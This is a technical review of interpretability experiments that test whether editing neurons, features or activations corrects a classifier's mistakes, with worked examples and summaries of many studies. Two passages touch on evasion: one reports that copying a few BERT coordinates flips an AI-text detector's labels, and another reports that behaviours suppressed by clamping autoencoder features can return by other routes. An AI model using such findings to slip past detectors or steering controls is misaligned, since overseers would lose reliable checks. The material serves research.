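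The blur results also show how much a flip rate depends on the starting margin. Blurring the region around the Boeing 737 landing gear lowered the margin by 5.69 on average and flipped 4% of predictions. For a feature associated with the fairings under an aircraft's wings, the margin fell by a similar amount, 6.29, but 54% of predictions flipped. This is probably because the 737 images started with larger margins, although an average drop can also hide large differences between images.

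The study measured the effect of suppression relative to its reconstruction baseline, the run with encoding and decoding only, which preserved 99.78% of the activations' variance:

$$\text{effect on the margin} = m_{\text{reconstructed}} - m_{\text{reconstructed, feature suppressed}}.$$

This baseline would matter even more in a test of corrections, because reconstruction alone might correct a misclassified sample that is very close to the boundary. The experimenter should attribute a correction to suppressing the feature only if the sample is still misclassified after reconstruction and becomes correctly classified when the feature is suppressed.

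The aircraft experiment tests whether removing evidence weakens predictions, most of which were probably correct already. When the larger region was blurred, the true class's probability fell by 0.321 and confidence in the original prediction fell by 0.322. These drops are almost equal because the two measures are the same number for a correctly classified image. If an image is misclassified, the second measure is confidence in a wrong class, and a drop in it could raise the probability of either the true class or another wrong one.

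The absence of flips therefore does not show that suppressing a feature could never correct an error. A misclassified photograph may be much closer to the boundary than the photographs in this study, and the suppressed feature may favour the wrong class. The 400 cases may also come from fewer than 400 photographs, since two neighbouring patches of one photograph can both be among a feature's top 50.

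### Restoring the original prediction

Patching from a clean run can restore the clean prediction without producing the true label, since the clean prediction may be wrong. Dikmen reports the two rates separately for his 180,740 patched runs. Patching the three positive controls (the first stage and the two main blocks) restored the clean prediction every time. The table gives the results for the other four places, which are branches inside the two blocks. Each range spans the lowest to the highest of the four averages, which count every recording equally.

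| Flip caused by the altered input | Patched runs that restored the clean prediction | Patched runs that gave the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 78.5% to 92.9% | 78.5% to 92.9% |
| Corrective | 67.7% to 78.6% | 15.1% to 24.6% |
| Lateral | 72.2% to 78.8% | 0.2% to 0.9% |

In a corrective flip, the model mislabels the clean recording but labels the altered one correctly. A patch that restores the clean prediction therefore brings the error back, which happened about 70% of the time. The 15% to 25% in the last column mostly measure how often the correct label survived the patch, and do not show that the patch repaired anything. In a lateral flip, the clean and altered predictions are both wrong, and patching almost never produced the true label.

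Restoring a prediction corrects it only when the flip was adverse. Even for adverse flips, the restoration rate depends on the averaging method. At the least effective of the four patching locations, patching restored 78.5% of adverse cases when every recording counted equally, but 41.2% when all the alterations were pooled. The recordings with the largest number of adverse alterations were evidently harder to restore.

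Each patch also replaced a whole tensor. With a hidden dimension of 256 and recordings of 111 to 200 time steps, that meant overwriting tens of thousands of numbers. We can't infer from the high restoration rates whether changing one of them would be enough.

### Increasing the dose

Testing a single replacement value gives the margin at only one activation level. Changing the activation in steps and recording the margin at each one shows where the label flips and whether it flips back.

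*SALVE* measures such curves for sparse-autoencoder features. If $c_j$ is the feature's contribution to activation $x_j$ and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit, the logit of class $i$, leaving out its constant, becomes

$$z'_i(\alpha) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\max(0,\,1-\alpha|c_j|)\,x_j.$$

The method scales the weights by the same factor for every class, so on a single forward pass this has the same effect as multiplying the activation $x_j$ by that factor.

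In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes, accuracy on churches stayed steady as the strength of the edit increased and then fell sharply. *SALVE* summarises each image's dependence on the feature by the critical threshold $\alpha_{\text{crit}}$, the smallest strength at which $z'_i(\alpha)$ reaches zero. For moderate edits, this is approximately

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{z'_i(0)}{\sum_j |c_j|\,w_{ij}\,x_j}.$$

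However, a logit of zero has no special meaning for the prediction. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally for any given image and edit strength. This leaves every label and probability unchanged, but it changes the edit strength at which a class's logit reaches zero. The label flips when another class's logit overtakes the leading one, which can happen while both are well above zero.

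*SALVE* therefore compares its critical threshold with $\alpha_{50\%}$, the strength at which accuracy on the class falls to 50%. The two were close in the ResNet-18 but further apart in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. There, another class's logit typically exceeded the correct class's logit well before the latter reached zero. The paper suggests this is partly because vision transformers tend to give less confident predictions. How well the critical threshold approximates the point where the prediction flips can therefore depend on the network.

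*SALVE* also calculates the threshold only for images where the class's logit starts above zero and eventually reaches zero. Images whose logit stays above zero under even the strongest edit don't enter the median, so the class can appear more dependent on the feature than it is. Averaging the smallest corrective change over only the corrected samples would create the same bias. A better summary gives the median change for those samples along with the share that no tested value corrected.

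Making a change larger can undo a correction, because the values of a unit that correct a sample may have an upper bound as well as a lower one. A large change can then misclassify a sample that a moderate change corrects, because another incorrect class scores highest. *SALVE* found a similar reversal in some networks, where accuracy on a class fell as the edit became stronger and then partly recovered.

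The best edit strength for one sample may also worsen predictions for others. The correction rates in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* come from a mild edit with a strength of 0.5, which gave the best balance between correcting errors and preserving correct predictions. Experimenters who choose a strength this way should use one set of images to choose it and another to measure the flip rates, because the chosen strength will tend to look better on the images used to select it.

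### A minimum report

| What to report | Details |
|---|---|
| Samples | How many were initially wrong and initially correct, and how the experimenter chose them |
| Edit | The unit or group of units, the original activation and the replacement value |
| Baseline | The result of the same procedure with no unit changed, including any autoencoder reconstruction |
| Margin | The value before and after the edit, and the leading rival each time |
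| Probabilities | The true class and the originally predicted class, before and after |
| Misclassified samples | Corrective flips, lateral flips, and shifts towards or away from the true class, out of all initially wrong samples |
| Correctly classified samples | Adverse flips from the same edit, out of all initially correct samples |
| Search | How many units and values the experimenter tried per sample, the share of attempts that worked, and the share of samples with at least one correction |
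| Dose | The range tested, the smallest change that corrected each sample, and the share that no value corrected |
| Averaging | Whether each attempt or each sample counts equally |

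## Why a single unit often cannot correct an error

Some errors cannot be corrected by changing any single unit. The evidence for the wrong label may be spread over so many units that changing one of them is not enough to reverse the prediction. The correct class must also outscore every other class, and a change to one unit that puts it ahead of some classes may leave it behind others. If the unit is in an earlier layer, later layers may offset part of the change. Changing several units at once can succeed in all of these cases, so testing units only one at a time will miss some corrections.

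### When rival classes need different changes

Suppose the experimenter changes a set $S$ of units in the last hidden layer, moving unit $k$ by $d_k$. The effects on the gap between two logits add up, so the true class $y$ beats a rival $c$ when

$$\sum_{k \in S} d_k\,(w_{y,k} - w_{c,k}) > z_c - z_y.$$

To correct an error, a change must raise the correct class's logit above those of all rival classes at once. In the three-class example, A must gain more than 1.25 on B and more than 0.4 on C. Zeroing unit 1 or unit 3 alone fails, but zeroing both gives logits of 1 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.5 for C, so the network predicts A.

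| Edit | A's gain on B (needs more than 1.25) | A's gain on C (needs more than 0.4) | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set unit 1 to zero | 2 | −0.6 | +0.25 |
| Set unit 3 to zero | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Set both to zero | 2 | 0.9 | +1.75 |

Zeroing unit 3 gains A more on C than zeroing unit 1 costs it there.

The margin measures only the gap to the leading rival, so it misses any gain a unit makes against the others. An experimenter who kept only the units that raised the margin would therefore discard unit 3. Recording each unit's effect on the gap to every rival avoids this. In the last hidden layer, these effects add up exactly, unlike changes in the margin, so they are enough to calculate the effect of any combination of units.

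Changing more units can also undo a correction. If the experimenter zeroes unit 2 as well, all three logits are zero, so A's logit is no longer higher than the others.

Conflicts between rivals do not by themselves require editing many units. If units can take any value and a solution exists, the linear program that minimizes the total change in activation has an optimal solution that edits no more units than there are rivals tied with the true class after the edit. In the three-class example, only B ends tied with A, and changing unit 2 is enough. Larger sets become necessary when each unit can move only a limited distance.

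### Evidence spread over many units

Suppose the true class trails a single rival by 5, and no unit can narrow the gap by more than 0.5 without leaving its natural range. At least 11 units then have to change for the true class to overtake the rival. Evidence spread across many units would also explain why suppressing one feature at a time flipped no predictions in the aircraft study.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, from September 2026, shows how more predictions flip as the set of changed units grows. BERT is a language model that turns a text into lists of numbers. The study takes 768 coordinates from each of its 12 layers, 9,216 in all, and treats each as a unit. A linear classifier uses all of them to classify the text as written by a person or an AI system. Because there are only two classes and no later layers, the result can't be affected by conflicts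 between rival classes or by later layers compensating for a change.

For each of six text generators, the experimenters used a second classifier, with a strong penalty on the number of coordinates, to select the most useful coordinates. This left between 53 and 92, depending on the generator and the training data. They then copied the values of these coordinates from an AI-written text into the representation of a human-written text on the same kind of subject. They repeated this with 20 random pairings of texts, and with random sets of coordinates of the same size. They also tried smaller sets, starting with the coordinates that had the largest weights in the second classifier.

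The table gives the percentage of human-written texts whose label flipped to "AI". The last column gives the percentage points of accuracy lost when the experimenters replaced each selected coordinate with its average.

| Generator | 1 coordinate | 5 | 20 | 50 | All selected | Random set | Accuracy lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
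| GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 1.71 | 3.13 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| MPT | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 1.13 | 1.52 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.48 | 1.73 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 0.13 | 0.58 | 2.02 | 5.43 | 8.15 | 0.79 | 1.06 |

Copying the full set flipped 10 to 16 times as many texts as copying a random set, while copying only the top-ranked coordinate flipped at most 0.13%. For Cohere, the flip rate stayed close to 0.1 percentage points per coordinate from the smallest set to the largest, so no small group of coordinates accounted for most of the flips. However, the coordinates were ranked using a different classifier from the one that made the predictions. The single-coordinate figures also come from one fixed coordinate, and searching all 9,216 for each text would probably find more flips.

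The classifier gave one human-written news article a probability of 0.007 of being AI-written. When the experimenters replaced 62 coordinates with their values from a news article generated by Cohere's model, the probability rose to 0.654. This is a change of about 5.6 on the logit scale, or an average of 0.09 per coordinate. A single coordinate would have had to contribute almost 5 to flip the label. Across the same set of pairings, the joint edit flipped only 47 of 750 texts.

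The selected coordinates hold most of the information needed for the task. A new classifier trained on them alone reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for the one that used all coordinates. Averaging out the selected coordinates lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 points for five of the six generators, and by 1.06 points for Cohere. The study concludes that the signal is redundant, because thousands of other coordinates carry enough of it to preserve most predictions.

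The comparison probably exaggerates how much easier it is to add the signal than to remove it. The training data contain equal numbers of human and AI texts, so the average lies halfway between the two classes. Replacing a value with the average therefore moves it, on average, half as far as copying one from the opposite class. The loss of accuracy is also a net figure, with newly corrected samples offsetting new errors. Copying values from human texts into AI-written ones flipped 0.65% to 5.74% of them, slightly less than copying in the opposite direction.

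The study is weak evidence about correction rates, since most of its flips turn correct predictions into wrong ones. It also edits stored values after BERT has finished running, so overwriting a coordinate from layer 1 leaves the values from layers 2 to 12 unchanged. In a real forward pass, those layers would compute new values from the edited one.

### Later layers that offset the change

When later layers do recompute, some of their units may counteract the edit. This happened in the ReLU example, where raising a unit that fed into unit 2 also raised unit 1 and kept B ahead. If the counteracting response is weaker, the correction is still possible but requires a larger edit. For example, if unit 1 rose by a quarter as much as unit 2, the upstream unit would have to rise by more than 1, instead of 0.833, for A to win. The experimenter could also hold unit 1 at its original value during the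 edit, but that would be a joint intervention.

Researchers have studied this kind of compensation, often called *self-repair*, mainly in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one layer led later layers to make up for part of the loss. The effect was most consistent for layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in how much the later layers' direct contributions changed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that a few neurons often accounted for most of a layer's compensation, while many others changed slightly in directions that largely cancelled out.

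Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these neurons oppose the edited unit all the time, rather than starting only when it is damaged, and that ablation removes what they were opposing. They tested this on language models that judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, so they could set a neuron anywhere between its values on the two statements. They call this setting the dose, $\lambda$, which is 1 at the neuron's ordinary value, $-1$ at its value on the partner, and 0 halfway between.

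They then measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the right answer at each dose, and found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution at the halfway point, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly that contribution depends on the edited neuron. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit is a *counterweight*. For example, a unit with a constant of 1 and a slope of −2 takes 1 point away from the right answer in an ordinary run and adds 1 point when the edited neuron is at the halfway value. The same slope applies throughout, so this change of sign doesn't involve a switch.

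The experimenters examined 81 later units and directions across four models, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the edited neuron. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This high share of counterweights may not be typical, because the experimenters had selected units whose weights linked them to words such as "true" and "false". They claim the response is linear only between the neuron's two natural values, since it levels off beyond them.

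Changing even an unusually important unit can fail to reverse the answer. In Llama-3-8B, one neuron accounted for 52.7% of the model's margin in favor of the right answer. Replacing its activation with its value from the opposite statement reduced the combined margin over the true and false versions from 7.78 to 3.67, so the model still favored the right answer on average. In each of the other three models, a pair of neurons accounted for 53.9% to 56.6% of the margin, and changing both neurons also left the average margin positive.

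The pairs also show why single-unit tests can mislead in earlier layers. Changing both neurons affected later units more than changing either one alone, and for small changes the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu attribute the excess to the unchanged neuron in a single-unit test, which still carries part of the signal.

These experiments began with correct answers and used a single task, so they do not show how often compensation prevents a correction. The same mechanism could still reduce the effect of a correction. If an experimenter increases the activation of a unit that supports the true class, later units that compensate for it would oppose that class more strongly. Image classifiers may also have such compensating units, but none of these three studies looked for them. Changes to the last hidden layer avoid this problem because no hidden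 units come after it.

### A useful handle that is not the only route

Switching from units to sparse-autoencoder features doesn't remove the problem. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, studied language models after a behaviour had been suppressed by clamping selected features (holding them at fixed values). In four kinds of test, the behaviour could return in about 75% to 100% of the cases where clamping had suppressed it, while the clamped features stayed at or close to their fixed values.

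The features were still useful for changing the behaviour, since clamping them had worked at first, but the recovery shows that the model could also produce the behaviour without them. In the one test where Cui and colleagues traced the recovered behaviour, it depended mainly on the part of the activations that the autoencoder does not reconstruct, and other visible features contributed little. The behaviour could therefore return even if an experimenter clamped every feature that appeared relevant.

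Cui and colleagues deliberately searched for a way to restore the suppressed behaviour, so their rates measure whether another route exists, not how often the behaviour returns without such a search. They also studied language models, and used clamps to suppress behaviours rather than correct labels. Their results suggest that suppressing a feature may fail to correct a misclassified image because the evidence for the wrong class reaches the output in other ways. Even when suppression does correct the image, other features might have corrected it too.

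### Searching for the smallest correcting set

If no single unit corrects an error, one can try every pair, then every set of three, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A layer of 2,048 units has about 2.1 million pairs, 1.4 billion sets of three and 731 billion sets of four. Testing all the pairs is feasible in the last hidden layer, but in an earlier layer each test needs a new forward pass. *NeurFlow* calls an exhaustive search over groups of units computationally infeasible, even though it takes each group from a single layer.

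A short list of candidate units makes the search much easier. The on/off comparison by Usman and colleagues produced at most 10 suspect units in their tests, and 10 units have only 1,023 combinations. This search finds the smallest correcting set among the listed units, but a smaller set may exist that includes units not on the list.

A *greedy search* avoids testing most of the combinations by adding one unit at a time. The experimenter tests every unit, keeps the edit that helps most, then tests each remaining unit together with the edits already kept, and repeats this until the label is correct. Finding a set of five units in a layer of 2,048 takes about 10,000 tests. In the three-class example, a greedy search limited to zeroing picks unit 1 first and then unit 3, which corrects the sample.

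The search can stall if it relies on the margin. Suppose A has a logit of 0, and B and C each have a logit of 1. One edit lowers only B's logit by 2, and another lowers only C's by 2. Neither edit alone changes the margin, because the other rival still leads A by 1, but together they put A ahead by 1. A's probability is a better guide here, since it rises from 0.16 to 0.24 after either edit and to 0.58 after both.

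Another option is to start with a large set of units that corrects the sample and shrink it. Copying the whole last hidden layer from a correctly classified donor of the true class always corrects the sample, because the decision layer then receives the donor's activations. The experimenter then returns one unit at a time to its original value and leaves it there if the prediction stays correct. With the class-A donor used earlier, only the change to unit 2 remains. The smallest correcting set therefore has one unit when the values come from this donor, and two when the experimenter can only set units to zero.

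How small a set of units the search finds depends on which kind of minimality it guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal" for sets of units that preserve a network's output. The definitions also apply to sets that correct an error.

| Type of minimal set | Meaning for a correction | Tests needed in a layer of 2,048 units |
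|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Restoring at least one of the units brings back the error | About 11, by repeatedly halving the search |
| Locally minimal | Restoring any one of the units brings back the error | Up to 2.1 million, by repeated greedy passes |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller set within it corrects the sample | Every smaller set within it: 1,022 for a set of 10 |
| Cardinally minimal | No set with fewer units corrects the sample | Every smaller set in the layer, in the worst case |

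A locally minimal set can contain units that it does not need. Suppose the correct class A scores 1 below each of classes B and C. Changing unit P raises A by 1.5 relative to both, which corrects the sample. Changing unit Q lowers A by 1 relative to B and raises it by 1 relative to C, and changing unit R does the opposite. If a search ends with all three units changed, restoring Q or R alone brings back the error, so both appear essential. Restoring both leaves the sample correct because their effects cancel, but checking one unit at a time would not reveal this.

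Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass finds a subset-minimal set if the condition is *monotonic*, meaning that adding units to a successful set never makes it fail. Corrections are not generally monotonic. In the three-class example, zeroing unit 2 undoes the correction. To guarantee monotonicity, they require the set to work over whole ranges of inputs and replacement values instead of at a single point, and the ranges must also meet certain conditions.

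The approach was tested on small image classifiers. For a network that reads handwritten digits, a greedy search could zero all but about 20 neurons and keep the logits within a set tolerance. Only 58% of these sets still met the tolerance when the other neurons could take any value they reach over a range of similar inputs. The figure was 56% when the search set the other neurons to their average values instead of zero. Sets found with a proof always met the tolerance and were no larger, but finding one took 12 minutes on average instead of a fraction of a second. It took 90 minutes for a network trained on small colour photographs. These sets preserve an output instead of correcting it, but a correcting set found with one replacement value could be just as fragile, so the experimenter should test it with other values.

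## Whether the unit that fixes an error caused it

If overwriting one unit corrects a misclassified sample, that change was sufficient to produce the right label with the other units in the layer left as they were. This doesn't show that the unit caused the error. Calling it the cause implies that its original activation was wrong for the sample, and that the fault began in that unit rather than somewhere before it. It also suggests that no other unit could be blamed equally well. A correction can succeed even if all three of these claims are false.

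Suppose unit 2 in the three-class example adds the activations of two earlier units, and one of them outputs 0 when it should output 0.9. Unit 2's activation is then 0.5 instead of 1.4. Unit 2 added its inputs correctly, so the error came from the earlier unit. Raising unit 2's activation by 0.9 still corrects the sample.

Correction tests can easily lead researchers to mistake the unit that fixes an error for the one that caused it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of how researchers identify the working parts of language models, describes behaviours that need several components in series. Disrupting the components one at a time reveals all of them, but restoring them one at a time reveals only the last. Correction is a kind of restoration, so it tends to identify units near the output.

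A unit can also correct a sample because it favours the true class. Class A has the largest weight on unit 2, so a big enough increase makes the network predict A for any input, including samples of B and C. In an earlier layer, the edit might also work through a pathway that natural inputs never use. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that a successful edit to a language model does not show that the edited component was the best one to edit.

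### Two explanations for one error

Raising unit 2 by 0.9 makes A the predicted class, and so does setting units 1 and 3 to zero. The two edits share no units and suggest different causes of the error. The first suggests that unit 2 responded too weakly to evidence for A, and the second that units 1 and 3 responded to misleading evidence for B and C, respectively.

The weights and logits are not enough to determine which account is right, because that depends on the activations class A usually produces. In both of the hypothetical cases below, the network classifies a typical A sample correctly.

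| Usual activations for class A | What is unusual about the sample (2, 0.5, 1) | Edit that restores the usual values | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.4, 1) | Unit 2 is too low | Raise unit 2 to 1.4 | Missed evidence for A |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | Units 1 and 3 are too high | Lower unit 1 to 0.3 and unit 3 to 0.2 | Misleading evidence for B and C |

If A's usual activations are (2, 1.4, 1), zeroing units 1 and 3 corrects the sample by moving two ordinary activations to unusual values. If they are instead (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), raising unit 2 corrects it by pushing an ordinary activation far above its normal level, which compensates for a fault in the other two units. The weights, the sample and the successful edits are the same in both cases, so only information from outside the experiment can distinguish them.

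### The same edit on random units

A simple check is to make the same edit to randomly chosen units. These should come from the same layer and have similar typical activations, since zeroing a unit that is nearly always inactive changes little. If random units correct errors about as often as the chosen unit, the correction is no evidence that the chosen unit differs from the others. If they rarely do, the chosen unit has more influence over these errors than most. The comparison should use samples that were not used in the search, because a unit picked as the best of 2,048 on one image will beat a random unit on that image by construction.

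The result of editing a unit can depend on the quality of the edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads, each of which outputs 128 numbers. They selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished truthful from untruthful answers, and shifted those activations in the truthful direction. This improved the model's answers far more than applying the same procedure to random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which often had no noticeable effect.

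They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the selected heads, this edit worked about as well as training the model without restricting the change to particular heads. The trained edits at the random heads were often just as good. The original difference therefore arose because the simple edit happened to suit the selected heads, and it was not evidence that truthfulness was located there. Zeroing might likewise favour one unit over its neighbours for a misclassified image, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison with other replacement values.

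A unit may affect the output clearly more than random units do and still hold no information about the sample. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, which answered two-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the right answer's margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also barely changed the margin. The activations were almost the same for every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and the study found no evidence that this signal concerned any particular city.

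The same thing can happen in an image classifier. If a unit in the last hidden layer has the activation $a$ on every image, it always adds $a\,w_{c,k}$ to the logit of class $c$, just as the constant $b_c$ does. Zeroing the unit might correct an error, but only as adjusting the constants would. To rule this out, the experimenter can replace the unit's activation with its values on many other images. If zero corrects the sample and these ordinary values do not, we learn little from the correction about how the unit responded to this image. If most of the ordinary values also correct it, the sample's own activation was probably unusual.

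### The same edit on correctly classified samples

Zeroing units 1 and 3 in the three-class example leaves only unit 2, so the logits for any sample become $2a_2$ for A, $0.5a_2$ for B and $a_2$ for C. The network then predicts A whenever unit 2 is positive. The edit therefore corrects every misclassified A sample with positive $a_2$, but it also makes the network label every such B and C sample as A. Because the edit gives this prediction regardless of the sample's true class, the fact that it corrects an A sample does not explain why the network misclassified that sample.

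Raising unit 2 by 0.9 is less drastic but no more selective. It raises A by 1.35 relative to B and by 0.9 relative to C on every sample, so whether a label flips depends only on how far ahead the other class was. If this edit corrects many errors and spoils few correct predictions, the reason may simply be that the correct predictions had larger margins. To rule this out, the misclassified and correctly classified samples should start at similar distances from the boundary.

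Zeroing a unit can be more selective, because the effect is proportional to the unit's activation, so it is zero on images where the unit is off.

The correct predictions that the edit spoils also help show whether the unit caused the error. Suppose a unit responds to water and leads the network to label a photograph of a landbird as a waterbird. Zeroing the unit corrects the label, but may also cause errors on real waterbirds, where water had supported the right answer. Those errors are consistent with the unit having caused the original mistake. If the edit instead made the network label images of many unrelated classes as "landbird", it would seem to push predictions towards that label in general.

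In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that language models write small digits too often in answers to arithmetic questions, and traced this to neurons in late layers that favour particular digits. Removing a small set of these neurons corrected some wrong answers, which they present as part of their causal evidence that a bias towards small digits contributes to the errors. However, a neuron that favours "1" will favour it whether or not "1" is right. Removing it should correct some answers in which the model wrongly wrote "1" and spoil some in which "1" was right. If the gains and losses were equally common, the corrections would only confirm that the neuron promotes "1".

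### The same edit on unseen errors

If a unit is responsible for a type of error, changing it should correct other errors of that type. To test this, the experimenter applies the same replacement rule to the same unit on samples that were not used in the search but have the same true class and wrong label. If this corrects them too, it supports an explanation of the whole type. Otherwise, the explanation applies at most to the original sample, and the correction may have been a product of the search.

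Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, shows that such evidence can easily look broader than it is. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but it answered correctly in a simpler format. Copying the outputs of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful run into the failed one corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials. Copying the outputs from the failed run into the successful one caused the error in the simpler format.

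Sandoval ran all 1,000 trials at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always chooses the highest-scoring word, so they repeat essentially the same calculation and are not 1,000 separate tests. The test on five pairs of numbers is more informative. Only two of the pairs produced the error in the question-and-answer format. The edit corrected 9.8 and 9.11, the pair Sandoval had used to find it, but failed on 10.9 and 10.11, the only other pair with an error. Sandoval suggests that the model may divide two-digit numbers into tokens differently. He also describes the edit as succeeding on 80% of pairs, but that figure includes the three that had no error to correct.

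Success on unseen errors is stronger evidence that the edited units caused them when the edit has little effect on unrelated samples. In the capital-city experiment, the 12 neurons chosen on ten questions also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones, partly because their activations hardly depended on the question. An edit to such neurons acts like a change to the constants, so it affects unrelated samples as well as unseen errors.

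### Whether the unit's activation was abnormal

The two versions of the three-class example differ only in the usual activations for class A, so an experimenter has to measure those activations to tell which version applies. The comparison group is correctly classified samples of the true class, preferably ones that otherwise resemble the misclassified sample.

| Sample's activation | Effect of restoring a usual value | Interpretation |
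|---|---|---|
| Unusual for the true class | Corrects the sample | The abnormal activation contributed to the error, though its origin may be upstream |
| Unusual for the true class | Does not correct it | The abnormality is irrelevant, or it is only part of the problem |
| Ordinary for the true class | Little change, though a more extreme value corrects the sample | The edit compensates for a fault elsewhere |

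By itself, an unusual activation is weak evidence that the unit caused the error. If we call the outer 5% of a unit's values unusual, an ordinary image will have about 100 unusual activations in a layer of 2,048 units. An error can also occur when every activation is within its normal range.

Units whose activations differ reliably between two groups of inputs may have little influence on the output. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested this in four image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class, they divided the units in a layer into 16 equal groups, based on how active each unit was overall and how much more it responded to that class than to others. They then trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to recognise the class from each group's activations. They also set each group's activations to zero and counted how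 many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

The probes worked best on highly selective groups of units, including those that responded more to other classes than to the class in question. Removing even highly informative units often had little effect. Large falls in a class's rank came mainly from removing units that were selective for that class and highly active, especially in AlexNet and VGG16. In AlexNet, removing one such group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places out of 1,000, whereas removing any one group lowered "junco", a bird, by no more than 60. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, other groups also mattered.

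The way zeroing works explains part of this pattern. A unit that responds mainly to other classes tends to be weakly active on images of the target class, so setting it to zero there changes little. If it is strongly active on one of those images by mistake, it could contribute to an error, and zeroing it would then have a larger effect. Hayne and colleagues removed whole groups of units and measured damage to a class, so their results do not show how often a single selective unit can correct an error. They do show that a unit's usefulness for identifying a class poorly predicts how much the network relies on it.

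Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found a similar gap in language models when they studied errors directly. They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer medical questions, and trained probes to recognise hallucinated answers from the models' activations. The probability that a probe scored a hallucinated answer above a correct one ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The information was widely spread, since about 300 randomly chosen neurons worked as well as the same number of the individually most informative ones.

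Vankadaru and colleagues then took questions they had held back and changed the neurons associated with hallucination. This moved the models' output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. These figures measure how much the output changed, not how many answers became correct. When the researchers compared answers directly, targeted changes did not do significantly better than the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Stronger changes did not reliably make correct answers more likely.

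The interval is wide relative to the effects. It includes no difference, but at its upper end the selected neurons would have more than twice the effect of random ones. Some of the 16 comparisons also had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the selected neurons were no better than random, and better evidence that changing either set did little to correct the answers. Vankadaru and colleagues intervened in one layer at a time and note that broader interventions might work.

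A learned direction can both distinguish inputs and change outputs, even when these roles are separate in the network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Parasite Features* with a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one but has no outgoing connections, so overwriting it can't affect the verb.

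However, a method that searches for a direction to overwrite can choose one halfway between the unused gender neuron and the direction that controls the verb. If the experimenter copies the component along this direction from a sentence about one woman into a sentence about one man, both coordinates rise by 1. The gender neuron moves from −1 to 0, which has no effect, and the verb's coordinate moves towards the plural. If it moves far enough, "is" becomes "are", and gender appears to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

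Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*, and they found examples in language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Overwriting a single unit cannot link two directions in this way, so the problem mainly affects edits to directions that an algorithm has learned.

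### Counting the alternatives

The evidence that a unit caused an error is stronger if few other edits correct the same error. Counting those edits requires specifying which replacement values are allowed, because with unlimited values some alternatives nearly always exist. Leaving aside ties, each unit in the last hidden layer has one class with the largest weight on it and one with the smallest. With 2,048 units and 1,000 classes, the average class therefore has the largest weight on about two units and the smallest on about two others. A large enough change to any one of these units would correct every error in that class.

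*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* gives an unusually complete count for small groups of neurons in three language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model has to identify Simba and then answer "Scar". The experimenter wrote 20 of these questions and, for each model, kept only those where it answered the full question and both of the simpler questions within it correctly by a sufficient margin.

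For each question, the experimenter selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). A flip meant that the model now preferred "Simba". This turns a correct answer into a wrong one, but the mistake is relevant because the models often gave the intermediate answer without any intervention on questions they got wrong. The experimenter then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, including the empty one.

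| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
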